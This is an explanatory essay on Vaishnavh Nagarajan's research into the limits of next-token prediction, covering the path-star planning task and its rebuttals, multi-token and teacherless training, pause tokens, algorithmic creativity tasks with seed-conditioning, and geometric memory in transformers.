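A classifier that relies on grass still does well on new photographs from the same source as its training data. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a language model that learns the wrong rule and fails even on new examples of the same kind it trained on.

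They begin with the familiar criticism that errors can build up in autoregressive inference, where a model generates text by feeding its own earlier outputs back in. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that 200 tokens are all correct is $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. But a model that is 99% accurate at each step has learned the task well, and a program that checks its output and backtracks might recover a correct answer.

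Teacher-forcing trains a model to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens, even where the model would have written something else. Bachmann and Nagarajan ask whether this always produces an accurate next-token predictor. Defenders of next-token prediction usually cite the chain rule of probability, by which a product of next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over text. But the chain rule doesn't show that training will find the right probabilities.

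### The path-star task

A path-star graph has several separate paths of equal length leaving one central node. For example, the paths S–A–B and S–C–D might leave a central node S, with S as the start and D as the goal. The prompt lists the edges in random order, such as "C D, S A, A B, S C", followed by the start and the goal. The correct answer is S, C, D. Only the first step involves a choice, and working backward from D settles it because the only edge into D comes from C.

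Under teacher-forcing, the model already sees C when it has to predict D. It can find the edge that begins with C and copy the other end, without using the goal. On a longer arm, it can predict every node after the first in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

Once the model can follow edges, it learns nothing more from predicting the later nodes. Only predicting the first node then requires the backward search, and it gives the model little guidance in learning that search. On an arm of five nodes, the model has to trace three edges back from the goal. If it has ten candidate operations for each edge, there are 1,000 combinations, and a nearly correct combination predicts the first node no better than a wrong one. The arms in the small example are too short to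 show this, because the first step is always the node just before the goal, and Bachmann and Nagarajan note that a model can easily learn that.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models on 200,000 graphs with node labels drawn from 100 numbers, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. Each example put a different graph in the prompt. They call this the in-context task, to distinguish it from a later one in which the model memorizes a single graph in its weights. The models were GPT-Mini, a small transformer trained from scratch; GPT-2 Large, a transformer pretrained on ordinary text; and Mamba, a recurrent model rather than a transformer. All three scored about $1/d$ on graphs with $d$ paths, as if they picked the first step at random. With 20 paths they did worse than that, and GPT-Mini and Mamba scored zero.

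For GPT-2 Large, Bachmann and Nagarajan report these percentages of correct paths (in the third row, of correct first nodes):

| Training | 2 paths of 5 nodes | 2 paths of 20 | 5 paths of 5 | 10 paths of 5 | 20 paths of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random first step | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Teacher-forcing | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| First node only | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
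| Teacherless | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Reversed path | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

When the researchers gave a trained model a random first step, it followed the arm it started to the end at least 95% of the time, even if that arm led away from the goal. The exception was the graph with 20 paths, which the models barely learned to fit. GPT-Mini also rarely made mistakes on arms of 40 nodes once it had the correct first step, so accumulating errors were not the problem.

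Writing the path in reverse, from the goal to the start, leaves only one possible answer at each step. Training on reversed paths nearly always worked, which shows that the models can learn the backward search when the training text spells it out.

Teacherless training has the model predict several future tokens at once, with the correct earlier answer tokens replaced by a repeated dummy token so that the model can't cheat by reading them. Trained this way, GPT-2 Large solved some of the easier graphs. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as one would expect if it was working backward. GPT-Mini solved only the smallest graph and Mamba solved none, mostly because they couldn't fit even the training data with this method.

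In the third row, models trained on the first node alone also failed, so that node is hard to learn even without the cheat. Training on the other nodes could have helped, but the cheat lets the model predict them without learning the right rule.

Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish the Clever Hans cheat from ordinary shortcuts. An ordinary shortcut relies on a spurious feature that links the question to the answer. That feature is in the data regardless of the training method, and relying on it usually fails when the data change. The Clever Hans cheat instead links one part of the answer to the next. It is possible only because teacher-forcing reveals the earlier part, and it fails even on the same kind of data the model was trained on. More training examples don't remove the cheat, because it works on all of them.

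They conjecture, but haven't tested, that something similar affects stories. A novelist may plan the resolution before writing the conflict, but a model that sees the conflict and the backstory can predict the resolution without learning to plan it. They found that teacherless training learns three-digit addition from fewer examples than teacher-forcing does, though they couldn't say exactly what the cheat is in that case. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof, tested no very large models, and don't know whether the failure affects everyday text.

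### Frydenlund's challenge

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) reproduced the failure and then varied the task. When the prompt put the question before the graph and kept each arm's edges together, a small transformer learned the task under teacher-forcing in all 11 runs, with two to five arms. But with this layout the model can find the first step by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks.

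When the edges were fully shuffled, standard language models, in which each token can use information only from earlier ones, still failed every time. An encoder-only model, in which every token can use information from every other, succeeded in nearly all runs once the training data paired each graph with more than one goal. But it was trained with some of the answer tokens hidden at random, which also blocks the cheat. The most direct counterexample was an encoder-decoder model, which reads the prompt in both directions but writes from left to right. It learned the shuffled task under ordinary teacher-forcing in up to 45% of runs.

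A year later, in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) got standard language models to learn small shuffled graphs too. Generating new graphs throughout training wasn't enough by itself, so the experiments added one further change. Hiding or replacing some answer tokens worked, as did mixing arms of different lengths or choosing the goal from anywhere along an arm. The last two changes leave the cheat available. According to Frydenlund, they work because finding a goal two steps away is a smaller version of finding one four steps away, so the model can learn the backward search gradually. Frydenlund concludes that the original claim about next-token prediction is "unfounded, or at least extremely limited".

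That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks next-token training can't teach planning at all, but a weaker objection to the mechanism, since both sides agree that the first node alone gives too little help with the steps in between. In an FAQ on his site, Nagarajan says he would expect a model to solve the task if the training data mixed graphs of varying complexity. None of Frydenlund's methods scaled to larger graphs, and with the original data settings, choosing the goal at random worked in only 3 of 20 runs. The dispute is now mostly about how often real training data lack easier versions of a problem, which path-star experiments can't settle.

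### Later training methods

Other researchers have since used the task to test new training methods. In *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, including Kolter, kept teacher-forcing but changed the training text. In some examples, they inserted a copy of a later piece of the path before the first step, between special markers. With 200,000 examples, this raised accuracy from chance to 100% on graphs with 2, 5 and 20 paths of five nodes, even when the model wrote its answer in the ordinary way. On graphs with two paths of ten nodes, accuracy stayed near 50%, but it reached 91% if the model first wrote its own subgoal.

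*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compared six training methods on 300,000 graphs. On graphs with five paths of length five, only the method that predicts the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy. Models that predicted four tokens at once failed. But results from different papers are hard to compare. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) points out that some earlier methods were trained on fresh graphs in every batch, and attributes their weaker results in its own tests to going back to a fixed set of 200,000 graphs.

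Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* that training a model to predict just one extra token can be enough for it to learn the right rule. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, their model reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 examples, while next-token training stayed at 50% however much data they used. Training still gave the model the correct earlier tokens, so hiding them isn't essential. For a simplified two-layer transformer, they proved that the extra prediction leads the first layer to find the goal and the second to find the node before it.

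They also built a tree that branches at every step, which makes the Clever Hans cheat impossible. On this tree, next-token training improved with more data and larger models, as Bachmann and Nagarajan's account would predict. But multi-token training still performed better in most settings, so blocking the cheat can't be its only advantage.

### Nagarajan's replies

Some readers told Nagarajan that their favorite language model easily solves the path-star task. He answers in the *FAQ* that the result is not about what current models can do. The task shows that training a model one token at a time on demonstrations of a skill it lacks can fail to teach that skill, even with plenty of demonstrations.

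Others asked whether reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers) or chain-of-thought (having it write out intermediate steps) would solve the problem. Nagarajan replies "Totally!" but asks whether a better objective in the first stage of training would save data and computing power. He also doubts that rewards can teach every skill a model lacks, particularly in creative work, where success is rare. And he wonders whether some tasks need a "spark" that no written steps supply.

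For this task, the written steps probably matter more than the reward. A reward for a correct path gives a model little more information than the correct first node does, and models trained on that node alone learned nothing. A model that can write the path backward before answering can solve the task easily. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) measures how many steps ahead models can plan without writing them down. It avoids reinforcement learning because that training usually lets a model write out its reasoning.

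Nagarajan concedes that the complete failure requires paths that don't branch, and that language does branch. He therefore argues for its practical relevance mainly on grounds of efficiency, since a model may waste training on such cheats even if it eventually gets past them. The best evidence of such waste comes from Huang and colleagues. Models trained on next-token prediction learned to plan on their branching trees, but fell furthest behind when data or model size was limited. On a set of logic puzzles, a next-token model solved 10%, while a model trained to predict seven tokens at a time solved 87%.

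## What is his current research at Google about?

Nagarajan says he is currently interested in understanding the limits of next-token prediction and going beyond it. The path-star task exposed one such limit, in planning. In his other work at Google, he studies whether models need more computation before each token, whether next-token training makes their output less original, and how they store facts. His taste has also changed. On *Recorded Talks*, a page of his talks and posters, he writes that his early posters were too dense, and that he feels the same about his older research on generalization bounds compared with his later results.

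### Pause tokens

In each layer, a transformer computes one vector for every token it has read, so a short question gets less computation than a long one, even if it is harder. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) tried to remove this limit in *Think before you speak*, a project from Goyal's time as Nagarajan's intern. They added copies of a meaningless "pause" token to the end of the prompt and ignored the model's output until it had read the last pause. With 10 pauses after a prompt of $K$ tokens, the model computes $K + 10$ vectors per layer before it answers.

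It wasn't obvious that the pauses would help, because a pause carries no information and the new token adds only 1,024 parameters to a billion-parameter model. The pauses could have had no effect or made the model's output worse.

The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 130 million parameters on 200 billion tokens of text. Pauses at random positions made up a tenth of the tokens, and the models did not have to predict them. They then finetuned the models (trained them further) on nine tasks, with 10 or 50 pauses after each prompt. With pauses in both stages, the larger model beat one trained without pauses on eight of the nine tasks. It scored 18 points higher on SQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage, and 8 points higher on CommonSenseQA. On GSM8k, a set of math word problems, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. For each task, the researchers reported the better of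 the results with 10 and 50 pauses, which slightly favors their method.

When the pauses appeared only in finetuning, the gains were smaller and less common, and accuracy on GSM8k fell. Adding periods to the prompts of an ordinary model had no effect. The model apparently has to learn to use the pauses during the first stage of training, which takes the most compute. Goyal and colleagues call this requirement their most important limitation. The smaller model improved on only six tasks, although it might be expected to need more help. They conjecture that it has too few parameters to use the extra vectors.

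Pauses add less computing power than chain-of-thought does. All the pauses pass through the network in parallel, so a 24-layer model still performs 24 steps in sequence. If it writes 50 tokens of reasoning instead, each token depends on the one before, which allows about $50 \times 24 = 1{,}200$ steps. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows in theory that pauses let a fixed-depth transformer compute things it otherwise couldn't, but fewer than chain-of-thought does.

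For a while, commercial models seemed unable to use filler tokens. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler text than when answering directly, but warns against assuming the same of larger models. *Reading Between the Dots* has since reported that two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, carry out several steps of reasoning over dots or counting sequences. When the researchers copied a model's internal state at the filler positions from one question to another, the answers changed to match. The reasoning doesn't appear in the text of the answer, though the researchers could recover much of it from inside the model.

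### Four tests of creativity

In his slides on *Roll the dice and look before you leap*, Nagarajan calls creative thinking, such as inventing a word problem or an analogy, the next biggest challenge for language models. Extra computation can help a model find the right answer, but these tasks have no single right answer. A good response also has to differ from the model's other responses and from its training data.

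People disagree about what counts as creative, and it is hard to tell whether a model trained on most of the internet has produced something original. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore designed four artificial tasks that a program can score. They took two kinds of creativity from Boden's work in cognitive science. Combinational creativity finds new connections between familiar ideas. Their example is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever wrote it had to think of "sneakers" before writing about spies and shoes. Exploratory creativity makes new patterns that obey a set of rules, as in designing a puzzle.

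| Task | What the model has to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling discovery | Two children of one parent, then the parent | a1, a4, A |
| Triangle discovery | Three nodes that are all linked to one another | a, b, c |
| Circle construction | A shuffled list of edges that form a ring | (3,1), (2,3), (1,2) |
| Line construction | A shuffled list of edges that form a line | (3,4), (1,2), (2,3) |

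In the first two tasks, the model must learn a hidden graph from examples and store it in its weights. The other two have no stored graph. The score, which the paper calls algorithmic creativity, is

$$\frac{\text{number of different outputs that are coherent and not in the training data}}{\text{number of all outputs}}$$

Suppose a model writes 100 outputs and 60 are coherent. If 20 of those copy the training data and 10 more repeat other outputs, 30 are left and the score is 0.3. A triangle with its corners in another order counts as a repeat, and so does a ring shuffled in the same way as an earlier one, even if its nodes have different numbers.

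The sibling task shows why next-token training might do badly. The easy way to write "a1, a4, A" is to choose A first and then any two of its children, even though A comes last. This only requires learning which children belong to each parent, or 1,000 facts for 10 parents with 100 children each. But during next-token training, the model is given both children before it has to predict the parent, so it can use the Clever Hans cheat again and find the node they share. Once the model relies on this, training no longer pushes it to choose the parent in advance, so it has to learn which child can follow which, and there are $10 \times 100 \times 99 = 99{,}000$ such pairs.

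If the argument is right, next-token training will need more data here, whereas it failed outright on the original path-star task. Writing the parent first should make the sibling task easier. The other three tasks have no convenient order, so methods that only rearrange the training text shouldn't solve them.

The researchers finetuned Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with next-token training and with teacherless training. The teacherless version mixed in some next-token training, and both versions generated one token at a time at test time. Teacherless training raised the score on all four tasks, nearly fivefold on the two discovery tasks, even with a learning rate chosen to suit next-token training. The next-token models lost most of their points by copying training examples.

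They also tested a diffusion model, which starts from a fully masked sequence and fills it in over several rounds. With 90 million parameters, it scored up to five times as high as a next-token GPT-2 of similar size. The two models differ in more than their training objective, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the objective. Teacherless training helped small transformers little or not at all, probably because they are hard to train that way.

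The one test on ordinary text, summarizing news, gave modest results. On one data set, larger GPT-2 models trained with the teacherless method wrote slightly more varied summaries at the same quality. On the other data set, the difference was not always noticeable.

### Seed-conditioning

Language models usually produce varied output by sampling, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Nagarajan and his co-authors tried putting the randomness into the prompt instead. In seed-conditioning, every training example begins with a seed, a string of random characters unrelated to the example. At test time, the model gets a new seed and always writes the most probable next token.

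The model's outputs vary with the seed, although it could ignore the seed and write the same thing every time. Nagarajan and colleagues found that these outputs scored as well as those from ordinary sampling, and sometimes better. Longer seeds worked better. Nagarajan and Wu (2025) called the method "hash-conditioning" in an earlier workshop version, *Multi-Token Prediction Boosts Creativity in Algorithmic Tasks*.

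Without seeds, Gemma scored close to zero even with sampling, because it kept writing nearly the same outputs. Replacing the seed with pause tokens didn't help, so the benefit can't come from extra computation alone. For GPT-2, the advantage of seeds on the discovery tasks depended on a common default setting that limits sampling to the 50 most likely tokens. Seeds did not improve the diffusion model.

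The researchers say they don't understand why arbitrary seeds work. They speculate that a model without a seed has to consider many possible ideas at once and average over them at each token, while a seed lets it choose one idea at the start. In the sibling task, that would mean choosing a parent before writing the first child.

*PRISM* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning problems. It adds random noise to the model's internal representation of certain special tokens, during both training and use, and pairs each question with several valid answers. The model learns to use the noise to select among them. According to *PRISM*, a model that ignored the noise would have the same expected training loss, yet training produces one that uses it. If so, the loss alone doesn't explain this result, and the original question is still open.

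Seed-conditioning also requires special training, which ordinary sampling does not. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) includes a version that avoids this training by prompting an ordinary model to write a random string and then use it to guide its choices.

### What the tasks leave out

Nagarajan and his co-authors say the skills their tasks require are necessary for creativity but far from sufficient. The tasks draw on far less knowledge than a person has, and new outputs always have the same form as the training examples. The tasks also leave out transformative creativity, Boden's third kind, and the personal and cultural values that matter in most creative work. Even the better training methods produced far too little variety on some tasks.

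They also write that failure on a minimal task guarantees failure on more complex ones. This claim is too strong, because Frydenlund's models learned small path-star graphs once the training data were more varied.

The result is about a training objective and does not limit what today's AI systems can do, some of which proved open mathematical conjectures in 2026. Nagarajan and his co-authors limited their argument to learning from examples and made no claim about how well reinforcement learning or chain-of-thought would do. But they doubted that a model can search a very large space efficiently by writing out its thoughts, since it might have to list every candidate. However, their score rewards a model for having many different ideas, and a proof needs only one good idea.

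### Two ways to store facts

The discovery tasks require a model to combine facts from its weights, and Nagarajan's 2026 ICML paper is about how a model arranges those facts. In a plain-language summary, the researchers use the example of which countries border each other. A model could store this information as a table of neighboring pairs or as something like an atlas. The atlas would also show that Portugal is far from Poland, even if no training sentence mentioned both.

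The table is associative memory. The model represents each item $u$ by a list of numbers $\Phi(u)$, its embedding, and these embeddings are arbitrary and nearly perpendicular to one another. A matrix holds the facts:

$$W = \sum_{(a,b)} \Phi(a)\,\Phi(b)^\top, \qquad \text{score}(u,v) = \Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v)$$

The sum runs over all pairs in the training data. If the embeddings have length 1, every term is close to 0 unless $a = u$ and $b = v$, so the score is about 1 for a training pair and about 0 for any other. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) credits Bietti and colleagues with introducing this view of transformer weights in 2023, though the idea builds on work on neural computation from the 1980s.

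Geometric memory is like an atlas. In its simplest form, it has no matrix $W$, and the score for two items $u$ and $v$ is the dot product of their embeddings, $\Phi(u) \cdot \Phi(v)$. The model stores facts in the positions of the embeddings, so two items that never appeared together can still have a meaningful score.

### Path-star graphs in the weights

Noroozizadeh and colleagues returned to the path-star graph to see which kind of memory models use. In their in-weights version, all examples come from one huge graph that never appears in the prompt. Some examples train the model to name a neighbor of a given node, and together these cover every edge. Others train it to produce the whole path from the center to a given endpoint. They held back some of the paths for testing, so the model had seen the edges of those paths only one at a time.

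Transformers and Mamba models both succeeded on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with accuracy as high as 100%. This held even when the path examples trained them only on the first node, the hard step that models could not learn in-context.

This is difficult to explain if the model uses a lookup table. To find the first node of a ten-step path, it would have to look up the node before the end, then the one before that, and so on, without outputting any of these intermediate nodes. Learning to do this from the final answer alone should take time that grows exponentially with the length of the path. When the researchers froze the embeddings so that training could not rearrange them, the models did fail.

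With trainable embeddings, nodes on the same path end up close together. The model then only has to choose the center's neighbor that lies closest to the end of the path, which replaces a long chain of lookups with a single comparison. The embeddings showed this pattern even on paths held back for testing.

The setup gave the models some help. For the large graphs, the training data had to include each edge in both directions, because a model trained on "A leads to B" often can't produce A when given B. The researchers also added pause tokens, which made the results more stable.

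### Why not a lookup table?

Noroozizadeh and colleagues rejected the obvious explanations for why a model might learn a geometry instead of a lookup table. Training on path-finding doesn't explain it, because the geometry also forms in models trained only on single edges. These networks can also learn a lookup table, since a model with frozen embeddings and one trainable layer memorized every edge of tiny graphs.

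A lookup table is also much faster to learn. In wide models on the tiny graphs, it formed within 2 training steps, while the geometry took about 100. Finally, the geometry isn't much more compact. A path-star graph has about as many edges as nodes, and the researchers give an informal proof that a lookup table for it is at most twice as complex as the geometry, and in some cases no more complex. They call this the memorization puzzle, and acknowledge that a subtler measure of complexity might still resolve it.

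Nagarajan and his coauthors have a partial explanation of where the geometry of the embeddings comes from. They studied a two-layer network with shared weights, which cannot store an ordinary lookup table. Its embeddings line up with the leading eigenvectors of the graph, a tendency called spectral bias. (An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning.) For a ring of nodes, for example, the embeddings form a circle with the nodes in order, using only two of the 100 available dimensions.

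Leading eigenvectors carry information about distant nodes. Let $A$ be the matrix with a 1 for every linked pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Each entry of $A^{\ell}$ counts the $\ell$-step routes between two nodes. $A^{\ell}$ has the same eigenvectors as $A$, but stretches each by the $\ell$-th power of the amount that $A$ does. If $A$ stretches one direction by 2 and another by 1, $A^{10}$ stretches the first 1,024 times as much as the second. A network that keeps only the leading directions of $A$ therefore keeps mostly long-range structure, even though it trained on single links.

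Earlier theories attributed this bias to too few dimensions, a penalty on large weights, or training on longer routes, but it appeared here without any of them. The researchers offer a partial proof that training removes the weaker eigenvectors from the embeddings until the updates cancel out. But the small network can't store an ordinary lookup table, so they can't use it to explain why a transformer that could store one learns a geometric representation instead.

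Transformers also form a messier geometry than the small network does. The researchers conjecture that transformers mix in some associative memory, which would mean that their geometry could be improved. A stronger geometry might help models connect facts scattered across their training data, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that geometry may already explain why next-token models scored above zero on the discovery tasks. So far, the clear successes have been with small and medium-sized models on artificial graphs. Models that answer without writing out steps have had mixed results on questions in ordinary language, such as "What is the calling code of the birthplace of Frida Kahlo?"

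Geometric memory could also make a model's knowledge harder to correct, because moving one item's embedding changes its distance to all the others, whereas an entry in a lookup table can be changed on its own. Nishi and colleagues had found that editing facts becomes difficult when a model has memorized a graph with cycles. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect that geometric memory may limit unlearning, the deliberate removal of facts from a model, for similar reasons. They also warn that a model may falsely link two items just because their embeddings are close.
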